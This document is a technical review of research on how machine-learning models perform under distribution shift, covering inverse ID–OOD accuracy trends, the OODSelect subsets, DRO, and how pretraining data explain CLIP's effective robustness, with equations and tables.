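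ID accuracy is highest at $w = 1$, so ordinary training pushes the model to use the tube as much as the lung. When the link is reversed or absent at the new hospital, each gain in ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy. When the link is half as strong, the model with $w = 1$ still beats the one that ignores the tube. It loses that advantage when $c$ falls below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41.

These models differ only in how much they use the tube. Suppose instead that two models both have $w = 0.5$, but one is poorly trained and extracts half as much signal from both features. With the link reversed, the poorly trained model scores 74.9 percent ID and 58.8 percent OOD, while the well-trained one scores 91.0 and 67.3. OOD accuracy now rises with ID accuracy, even though both models rely on a misleading feature. The direction of the trend depends on how the models differ as well as on the shift.

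### Camelyon17

Tumor detection at a new hospital is the best-known natural shift without a clear trend. Miller and colleagues trained many networks and simpler models on Camelyon17 and found that those with 95 percent ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. Most of this variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation considerably reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

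Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggests that models pick up artifacts of staining or sample collection that help prediction only at the training hospitals. Part of the scatter may also reflect which slides happened to be in the test set, because many images come from the same slide and look alike, so the test set contains less independent information than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few original images. OOD accuracy varied much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

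### Higher ID accuracy, lower OOD accuracy

Teney and colleagues re-examined Camelyon17 and found an inverse trend within the scatter. They started from ten networks that the WILDS team had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Among the 100 resulting versions of one network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The ID accuracies covered such a narrow range that the pattern was sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot.

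To widen the range, they trained 24 last layers at once with the loss

$$L = L_{\mathrm{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h), \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

where $h$ stands for the frozen network's features for image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th classifier's largest output. The gradient shows which features that output is sensitive to, so the second term penalizes classifiers that depend on the same ones. With these models the decline was obvious. It appeared alongside a region where both accuracies rose together, which suggests that OOD accuracy peaks and then falls as a model fits the training hospitals more closely.

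Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such patterns partly because researchers usually vary the architecture, and different architectures can learn much the same features. Researchers also tend to train every model for a fixed time and plot them all together. When Teney and colleagues plotted only their ordinary models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical line and the inverse trend disappeared. They make a similar criticism of *Spawrious*, which reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy after tuning every method for ID accuracy. All the methods had reached 98 to 99 percent, so there was hardly any variation in ID accuracy for OOD accuracy to correlate with.

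They also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets, using ERM and well-known alternatives such as class balancing. One dataset consists of scientific paper abstracts to be sorted into 172 categories, with ID and OOD data from different periods. Another is Waterbirds, where they used worst-group accuracy as the OOD measure.

Many of these points come from successive stages of the same training runs. On CIFAR-10, models stayed on a rising line throughout training, so training time does not always produce a trade-off. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common inverse trends are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 can be avoided, because methods that use extra knowledge of the task have exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues observed.

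If the baseline slopes downward (an inverse trend), a DRO model that gives up ID accuracy for OOD accuracy may land exactly on it. Its effective robustness $\rho$ is then zero, even though it makes fewer errors on the shifted data and its $\tau$ is positive. In that case, choosing models by ID accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues did for their tabular tasks, would also discard the DRO models with the highest OOD accuracy.

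### When can a benchmark reveal reliance on spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data does well on the OOD data. In the X-ray example, the hospital with $c = 0.5$ would be a misspecified benchmark, because the model that relies on the tube beats the one that ignores it there.

An earlier workshop version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is reliable only if the spurious correlation reverses in the OOD data or becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise ($c$ below 0.41 in the example). A strong positive trend should not appear under these conditions, so checking for one is a simple way to screen existing datasets.

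Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied this test to image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that many show accuracy on the line and are therefore misspecified. They also examined CivilComments and concluded that spurious correlations are a problem for text too. According to Stanford HAI, they recommend prioritizing benchmarks without the trend and not averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide the few cases where methods differ. They also advise against using evaluations that do not resemble the intended use to choose models.

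The argument weakens the case against DRO, but a positive trend does not prove that a benchmark is harmless. As with the models that have different amounts of signal, the trend can be positive even when a correlation reverses, if every model relies equally on the misleading feature. An audit therefore needs models that rely on different features.

The criterion also makes effective robustness hard to measure precisely, because a precise value of $\rho$ requires a tight baseline trend and a benchmark that passes this screening has no strong positive trend. FMoW has one of the tightest baselines in WILDS and would fail the screening. DRO's poor results on FMoW still matter to someone who classifies new satellite images, but they are weak evidence about how DRO handles a reversed correlation.

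### Searching inside the OOD set

A positive trend over a whole OOD set can also hide an inverse trend in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a four-step algorithm called OODSelect to find such parts.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a subset size $S$ and search for $S$ examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their ID accuracy.
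4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ is right on example $j$ and 0 otherwise. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the algorithm gives each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

$$\operatorname{corr}\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}),\; \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Zs}{\sum_j s_j}\right)\right) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

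The first term is the correlation across models after the probit transform, and the second keeps the subset close to the chosen size. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60 percent of the models for the search, 20 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for the reported results. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse trend.

The table gives the largest subset that met this threshold on each dataset. Each pair of correlations shows Pearson's coefficient first and then Spearman's. Spearman's uses only the models' ranks, so a few unusual models affect it less.

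| OOD data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 / −0.32 |
| CivilComments, new demographic group | 52,823 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 / −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 / +0.28 |
| VLCS, objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 / −0.43 |
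| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 / −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 / −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 / +0.35 |

The X-ray result is by far the strongest. In a subset of 40,000 images, more than half of the OOD set, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both below −0.96. For Camelyon17's hospital 5 and for PACS, however, Pearson's coefficient is negative and Spearman's is positive, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the negative values. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions are the same with Spearman's coefficient, but that is not true of these two subsets.

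A collection that includes many weak models can have a high Pearson correlation even if the good models differ widely in OOD accuracy. This could explain why the correlations for all of Camelyon17 are high despite the scatter that Miller and colleagues found. The rank correlation of only 0.48 for hospital 5 fits this explanation.

### Could the selection create the effect?

OODSelect picks examples after seeing which models get them wrong, so it could produce an inverse trend by chance, by selecting images that weaker models happened to get right. But a chance pattern should not carry over to other models, and the reported correlations come from models that the search never used. On the X-rays, the inverse trend also persisted, though less strongly, when the search and the final test used different architecture families. Random subsets showed a positive trend, as the full set did.

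Difficulty alone does not explain the results either. An image that every model misclassifies cannot give weaker models an advantage. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the examples that models most often misclassified, the correlation was usually near zero. There were exceptions, such as −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays, but OODSelect reached −0.98 with a subset of the same size.

These controls do not establish that spurious features are the cause, because wrong OOD labels could also reverse the trend. In a two-class task, a model that gives the true answer 90 percent of the time matches a wrong label only 10 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a model that gives the true answer 60 percent of the time. Measured accuracy on the mislabeled examples therefore falls as models improve, and this would also happen with new models of any architecture. Label errors could hardly affect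 three-quarters of the X-rays, but the X-ray datasets also followed different annotation guidelines, and disagreement about borderline cases would have the same effect as wrong labels.

Patient records give some evidence that the X-ray subset has a medical meaning. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs had a prevalence of 68 percent in the subset and 61 percent in the full set. The proportions of patients by sex and race, and of images with support devices, also differed significantly. The share of images without any finding was almost the same, at 39 and 38 percent, so a change in label frequencies cannot explain the inverse trend. These comparisons do not identify the feature that misleads the models, and Camelyon17 has no comparable records.

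A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy falls. In an invented example, a weaker model classifies 70 percent of a subset and 48 percent of the remaining images correctly, while a stronger model gets 68 and 85 percent. If the subset makes up 77 percent of the data, their overall accuracies are about 65 and 72 percent. The trend in the subset is inverse, but the stronger model loses only two points there and is still better for the hospital as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues would reply that the average hides the worse predictions that patients in the subset still get.

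The inverse trends also depend on which models are tested. Zero-shot vision-language models showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against calling these models robust, because the ID data and the subsets may both be new to them, or may both have been in their pretraining data.

The NeurIPS abstract states that the positive trend "can be an artifact" of aggregation, while the full paper states that it "is often an artifact". The evidence supports the weaker wording, "can be", because the inverse subsets range in size from 6 to 77 percent and two of the seven fail the rank test.

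### Wrong labels in the training data

Label errors in the training data can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows this on a version of FMoW in which the labels are correlated with the domain. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With added label noise, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose if the models were trained until they fitted the wrong labels. If training stopped earlier, the positive trend remained. On Colored MNIST, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with more, even though the OOD test labels were clean.

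This is a particular concern for objectives such as CVaR, whose emphasis on mislabeled examples could encourage the memorization that reverses the trend. Resistance to noise may not be enough, though. *Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that several domain generalization methods can learn stable features despite noisy labels, but no clear evidence that they generally perform better as a result.

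### DRO where the trend breaks

Where the trend fails, a robust objective could improve OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts, but it may not. On Camelyon17, two models with the same ID accuracy can differ by 45 points at the new hospital, yet group DRO did no better there than ERM. Liu and colleagues also found no advantage for DRO on tabular shifts with weak linear relations between ID and OOD accuracy.

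Zhou and colleagues expect methods that use group labels to do well on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, where the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot, and to help less with the subtler shifts in collections like DomainBed. Group DRO's results on Waterbirds and CelebA fit this prediction, but *Spawrious* points out that neither dataset has an unseen test domain.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that on Colored MNIST, baseline methods did well in domains where color and label had their usual relation and poorly in a domain where the relation was reversed. Adding another training domain with the usual relation did not solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed relation brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to the median.

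An example shows why group DRO would need the same help. Suppose a digit's shape gives the right label 75 percent of the time in every domain, while its color does so 90 percent of the time in one training domain and 80 percent in the other. A model that uses only color then has a worst-domain training accuracy of 80 percent, which beats the 75 percent of a model that uses only shape, even if color is right only 10 percent of the time in the test domain. If training included a domain where color was right 20 percent of the time, the color model's worst-domain accuracy would drop to 20 percent, and the shape model would be better.

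Experiments on medical data suggest that methods designed for new domains may not beat ERM even when a spurious correlation strongly reverses. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), such methods beat ERM significantly only when the researchers added a spurious correlation so extreme that ERM did worse than chance after it flipped. Even then, the methods did much worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

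More training data can also reduce how much a robust objective could improve on ERM. In a version of Colored MNIST that Zhou and colleagues tested, ERM trained on 500 images reached 69 percent OOD accuracy, compared with 82 percent for a model trained on gray images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90 and 93 percent, so a robust objective could have gained at most about three points by ignoring color.

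Nobody has reported DRO results on the OODSelect subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues varied the architecture, pretraining, initialization and training settings of their models, but did not compare training objectives. They have released the subsets, so other researchers could use them to compare DRO and ERM models of equal ID accuracy. The comparison should also include the remaining OOD examples, because a gain on a subset could come with a larger loss on the rest.

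## How far does large-scale pretraining lift models above the trend?

Pretraining on broad data has lifted image models much further above the baseline trend than robust objectives have. The gain ranges from nothing to more than 50 points, depending mostly on the pretraining data and the kind of shift. A robust objective can only reweight or alter the examples it has, whereas pretraining adds new ones that may cover what the task's own training set lacks.

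### More data for ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 30 models trained on much more data than the usual 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Some of the extra images came from other ImageNet classes, some from Instagram, and some from JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, those trained on extra data were the main ones above the trend line on ImageNet-V2, though only slightly.

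| Model | Training data | $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | ImageNet and JFT-300M | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.23 |

The largest gain came from the smallest collection, the full ImageNet set of about 14 million images. But the first three values differ by at most one point, and repeating ordinary training can change $\rho$ by that much, so their order means little. The last row is more informative because it shows that 300 million extra images can fail to produce any effective robustness.

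NoisyStudent uses self-training, in which one model labels the extra images and a new model learns from those labels. Its accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with an expected drop of 8.6. It did better on neighboring video frames, with a $\rho$ of 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings and other renditions, the best model trained with extra data had a $\rho$ of 29.1, compared with 11.2 for the best model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

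To test whether the amount of data matters, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to 1/32. They also trained models on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes and tested them on the same 125. Larger training sets gave higher accuracy, but $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 did not change. These experiments only shrink ImageNet, so they can't rule out that more data starts to help once ID accuracy is near its ceiling. But they suggest that extra images must be different in some way to bring effective robustness.

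### ImageNet pretraining for other tasks

ImageNet can also serve as the broad pretraining dataset for a smaller target task. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on three tasks and compared them with models trained only on each task's own data. The pretrained models were more accurate on both ID and OOD data in all three tasks. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images of FMoW, they moved up the existing line and gained no effective robustness. On iWildCam, they followed the separate line mentioned earlier. The strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also seemed to affect that line.

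Miller and colleagues suggest that viewpoint may explain the difference. ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, while each wildlife camera has only one, so pretraining may help a model handle angles that are missing from the iWildCam training set. Satellite images are always taken from above, so that would help less on FMoW. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the Gaussian theory, in which pretraining can move a model off the line only if the pretraining data contain information about the shift.

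Miller and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning them. They enlarged the images and allowed only answers that matched the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These zero-shot models formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Their accuracy was still lower on the new set. Since they had trained on neither dataset, this suggests that the new images are somewhat harder for current models, although people do about equally well on both.

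Two zero-shot CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line and below the zero-shot ImageNet classifiers. CLIP was trained on hundreds of times as many images as those classifiers, so on this shift, too, a larger pretraining set did not lead to greater effective robustness.

### How CLIP classifies images

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. One network turns an image into a vector $u$, and another turns a piece of text into a vector $v$. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, describes the training task as finding the text that belongs to an image among 32,768 candidates. With $N$ image-text pairs in a batch, the loss for image $i$ is

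$$-\ln \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/T)},$$

where $T$ is a learned constant that sets how much small differences in the cosine count. A second term does the same in reverse, finding the right image for each text. This loss is contrastive, meaning that it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. It is also an ordinary average over the training data, so CLIP has no worst-case objective.

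To turn CLIP into a classifier, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and computes its vector. The classifier picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. If the temperature $T$ is 0.01 and the cosines are 0.28 for the dog text and 0.24 for the cat text, the model assigns "dog" a probability $e^4 \approx 55$ times that of "cat". The class vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier, and computing them requires no labeled training images.

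### CLIP and a ResNet-101 at equal accuracy

OpenAI's best CLIP model, used zero-shot, has the same accuracy on the ImageNet test set as an ordinary ResNet-101. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares the two models on shifted data.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
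| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, so the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness, without a fitted line. The 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 are nearly three times the best result among the earlier models with extra data, and far more than the sampling error of about one point. CLIP's accuracy drops by 6.1 points on that test set, about half the other model's drop of 11.9.

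The ImageNet-A result exaggerates CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101 because the test set consists of images that a ResNet-50, a closely related model, got wrong. Class names explain very little of CLIP's advantage in the table. Using each test set's own names instead of ImageNet's raised CLIP's accuracy by 2.3 points on ObjectNet and had no effect on the other four shifted sets.

The paper's intuitive explanation is that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot have learned patterns that hold only there, although it can still rely on misleading patterns its pretraining data share with the test data. Consistent with this, the advantage mostly disappears when researchers train a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. The advantage may also depend on how many sketches and paintings were in CLIP's pretraining data.

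CLIP's advantage is largely confined to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* found that every CLIP model had a positive $\rho$ on these shifts, and a positive $\tau$ on all the shifts except ImageNet-V2. In the paper's other tests, CLIP models were generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) similarly found in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* that a large CLIP model kept 94 percent of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts, compared with 66 percent for a large vision transformer trained on 300 million images without captions. On artificially altered images, CLIP kept 68 percent and the vision transformer kept 71 percent.

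### Which ingredient matters?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet model in its data, its use of language and its loss, so its results alone can't show where its robustness comes from. Feuer and colleagues searched more than 200 published models for features that the robust ones share. They called a model robust if it had at least 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90 percent of that accuracy under natural shifts. Only CLIP and two similar models from Google, ALIGN and BASIC, qualified. All three used contrastive training on images and text, at least 400 million training examples, a large image network, and enough training to reach high accuracy.

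These features always occurred together, so the survey can't separate their effects. The accuracy threshold also favors large models and datasets whether or not these bring effective robustness, and the survey's figures suggest that they may not. A CLIP-style ResNet-50 trained on only 12 million image-text pairs had 36.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet and kept 71.5 percent of it under natural shifts. A ResNet trained on part of ImageNet had almost the same accuracy, 36.7 percent, but kept only 27.3 percent of it.

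Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, ran controlled experiments to separate five possible causes.

To test whether language during training explains CLIP's effective robustness, researchers built ImageNet-Captions from the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. For 94 percent of the photographs, the text contains the name of the correct class. They trained the same image network on these photographs twice, once with CLIP's loss on the captions and once with an ordinary classification loss on the labels. On most natural shifts, both models followed the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from the language network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

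**The contrastive loss.** Some contrastive methods use only images. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to match two altered versions of the same photograph. Models pretrained on ImageNet with several such methods had little or no effective robustness.

**Prompts.** Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model, varying the class names and the wording around them, and sometimes adding random words. Some versions had a higher $\rho$, but only because their accuracy had fallen. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses would have raised $\rho$ just as much.

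On the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that training on random subsets moves models along the line. This is the least direct part of their case, because those experiments used far smaller datasets than CLIP's.

**The kind of images.** CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues tried to reach the same level without a language model. They pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names. They trained the network as an ordinary classifier on the roughly 1.7 million images with exactly one match.

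| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second model is slightly less accurate on both measures and has similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Language helps indirectly because captions allow training on varied images that nobody has labeled by hand.

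The experiments strongly support the conclusion that CLIP's loss is not enough by itself, since the same loss produced no gain on ImageNet photographs. They provide weaker evidence that language contributes nothing at larger scale, because the models tested were much less accurate than OpenAI's and the supposedly language-free classifier got its labels from captions. The model trained on full ImageNet captions reached only 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and the YFCC models were below 40 percent, while OpenAI's best model reaches 76 percent. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

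### No best source of images

If the training distribution is what matters, the next step is to find a good one. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on six public sources, using 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each. The sources were Flickr (YFCC), Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, selected Reddit forums (RedCaps), and two collections from the wider web (LAION and Conceptual Captions).

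No pretraining source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while RedCaps gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. All six sources produced the same line on ImageNet-V2, so the choice of source mattered most on shifts whose images looked least like ImageNet photographs.

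Mixing two pretraining sources gave models robustness between that of models trained on either source alone. Models trained on 7.5 million image-text pairs each from YFCC and LAION had accuracies on a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs produced nearly the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, also gave accuracies on the line of a model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore predict how adding a new source would affect robustness without training another model on the combined data.

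These results complicate the claim that CLIP is robust because its data are diverse. A mixture of Flickr and web images is more diverse than either source, but models pretrained on the mixture are less robust than models pretrained on the better source alone. For a given shift, how the pretraining images relate to the shifted images seems to matter more than overall diversity.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the intermediate lines with a two-class model like the Gaussian one described earlier. Let $\theta$ be the direction that separates the classes in the pretraining data, and let $\theta_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ be the corresponding directions in the two test sets. In the limit of many dimensions,

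$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) = k\, r_{\mathrm{ID}} \cos(\theta, \theta_{\mathrm{ID}}), \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = k\, r_{\mathrm{OOD}} \cos(\theta, \theta_{\mathrm{OOD}}).$$

The numbers $r_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $r_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test set. The factor $k$ covers the amount of training data, the noise in them and the training algorithm. It is the same in both equations, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

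$$\text{slope} = \frac{r_{\mathrm{OOD}} \cos(\theta, \theta_{\mathrm{OOD}})}{r_{\mathrm{ID}} \cos(\theta, \theta_{\mathrm{ID}})}.$$

More data or a better algorithm therefore moves a model along its line, while different data can change the slope.

For example, suppose the two test sets are equally noisy and their directions are 60 degrees apart. Source A points in the ID direction, and source B points halfway between the ID and OOD directions. The slope is $\cos 60° / \cos 0° = 0.5$ for A and $\cos 30° / \cos 30° = 1$ for B. If the sources have equally strong signals, an equal mixture points 15 degrees away from the ID direction, and its slope is $\cos 45° / \cos 15° = 0.73$. At 80 percent ID accuracy, the OOD accuracies are 66 percent for A, 73 percent for the mixture and 80 percent for B.

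The same reasoning suggests a limit for group DRO. If its groups are data sources, it sets their proportions, and in this model no proportions can beat the line of the best single source. This isn't conclusive, because the model assumes that training recovers the direction of the data on average, so it doesn't cover an objective designed to favor another direction.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that filtering can help in this setting. If an existing robust model selects the examples that fit its predictions, a new model trained on them has a better expected slope than one trained on everything, though no better than the filtering model's. LAION's makers similarly filtered their dataset by discarding image-text pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3 under an OpenAI CLIP model.

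### Pretraining text and language models

Language models show a similar dependence on data. As described earlier, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the pretraining text shifts the curve relating the two kinds of loss. The table shows the size of this effect for their Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, each tested after training on about 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One pair trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and the other on a version of The Pile, a collection from many kinds of source. None of the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a third collection.

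| Pretraining text | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on PIQA | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |

All four models have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, so we can compare the other columns directly, as with CLIP and the ResNet-101. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, changing the architecture shifts the loss by at most 0.03, while changing the pretraining text shifts it by about 0.3. The pattern is similar on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. C4 gives the lower loss on both. The Pile gives the lower loss on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, by 0.5 to 0.9, so neither text is better on every test, as with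 the image sources.

Removing duplicates from The Pile moved the curve slightly, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, generally had a minor effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose to use only standard loss functions, so they did not test whether a robust objective could move the curve. They cite other work that found that gradually adding layers during training changes how the loss on text relates to accuracy on tasks, so the training method can matter.

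### Pretraining and objectives on one scale

CLIP and the adversarially trained Swin-B described earlier each have about the same ImageNet accuracy as a ResNet-101 evaluated in the same study, so they allow a rough comparison between pretraining and a worst-case objective. The table shows each model's accuracy minus that of the ResNet-101 from the same study.

| Test set | Adversarially trained Swin-B | Zero-shot CLIP |
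|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.2 | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.6 | +39.7 |
| Sketches | +12.9 | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +14.8 | +51.2 |

CLIP beats the adversarially trained model on every shifted test set, and only CLIP gains on new photographs. The models also differ in architecture, and the two studies seem to have scored ObjectNet differently, since their ResNet-101s got 19.1 and 32.6 percent. Neither difference could plausibly explain gaps of 20 to 40 points on three of the tests. However, adversarial training used only ImageNet, while CLIP needed over 300 times as many images to reach the same ImageNet accuracy. The table does not cover group DRO or CVaR.

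*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) is one of two studies that varied both the pretraining and the training method on the same tasks. It found pretraining to be among the best approaches when the test data came from conditions absent in training, and useful across many datasets, though not all. Algorithms designed for domain generalization brought limited improvement. The main exception was DANN, which helped in some cases by training a network to produce features that do not reveal which domain an image came from. The ranking of methods changed between datasets and shifts. Learned data augmentation, which uses a trained model to generate altered images, was highly effective when a spurious correlation in the training data did not hold in the test data.

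*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) combined seven pretrained models with five training methods on five image datasets. ERM with data augmentation was a very strong baseline when used with a suitable pretrained model. Both studies therefore support better pretraining over a more elaborate training method. But they compare methods by performance on shifted data, so their results are stronger evidence for a positive $\tau$ than for a positive $\rho$.

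## Is the gain from pretraining robustness, or familiarity with similar data?

Zero-shot CLIP scores 35 points higher on sketches than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs, so the ImageNet test set measures its ID accuracy. But CLIP trained on images from the web, so ImageNet may understate its accuracy on data like its training set, and the sketches may be less new to it than to the ResNet. Either effect would raise CLIP's apparent effective robustness.

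Robustness and familiarity are both plausible explanations for the gain from pretraining on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1 percent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04 percent had them in ImageNet's training set. In the ordinary ImageNet test set, 0.14 percent of images had near duplicates in LAION-400M and 2.67 percent had them in ImageNet's training set.

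### Predicting from two ID test sets

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr images, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models generally did better on ImageNet-V2 at equal ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better at equal accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Each group looked more robust when the ID test images came from the same source as the other group's training data.

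YFCC has no class labels, so Shi and colleagues derived them from the images' tags, much as Fang and colleagues had done with captions. This gave them a test set with 50 images for each of 451 classes. They then predicted OOD accuracy from the accuracies $x$ and $y$ on both ID test sets:

$$\beta(x,y) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

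$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f), \mathrm{acc}_2(f)\big).$$

On the logit scale, the baseline is now a plane instead of a line. As an invented example, let $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.2$, and take four models that lie exactly on the plane.

| Invented model | ImageNet test | Web test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained, small | 50 | 30 | 34.9 |
| ImageNet-trained, large | 70 | 50 | 55.6 |
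| Web-trained, small | 30 | 50 | 34.9 |
| Web-trained, large | 50 | 70 | 55.6 |

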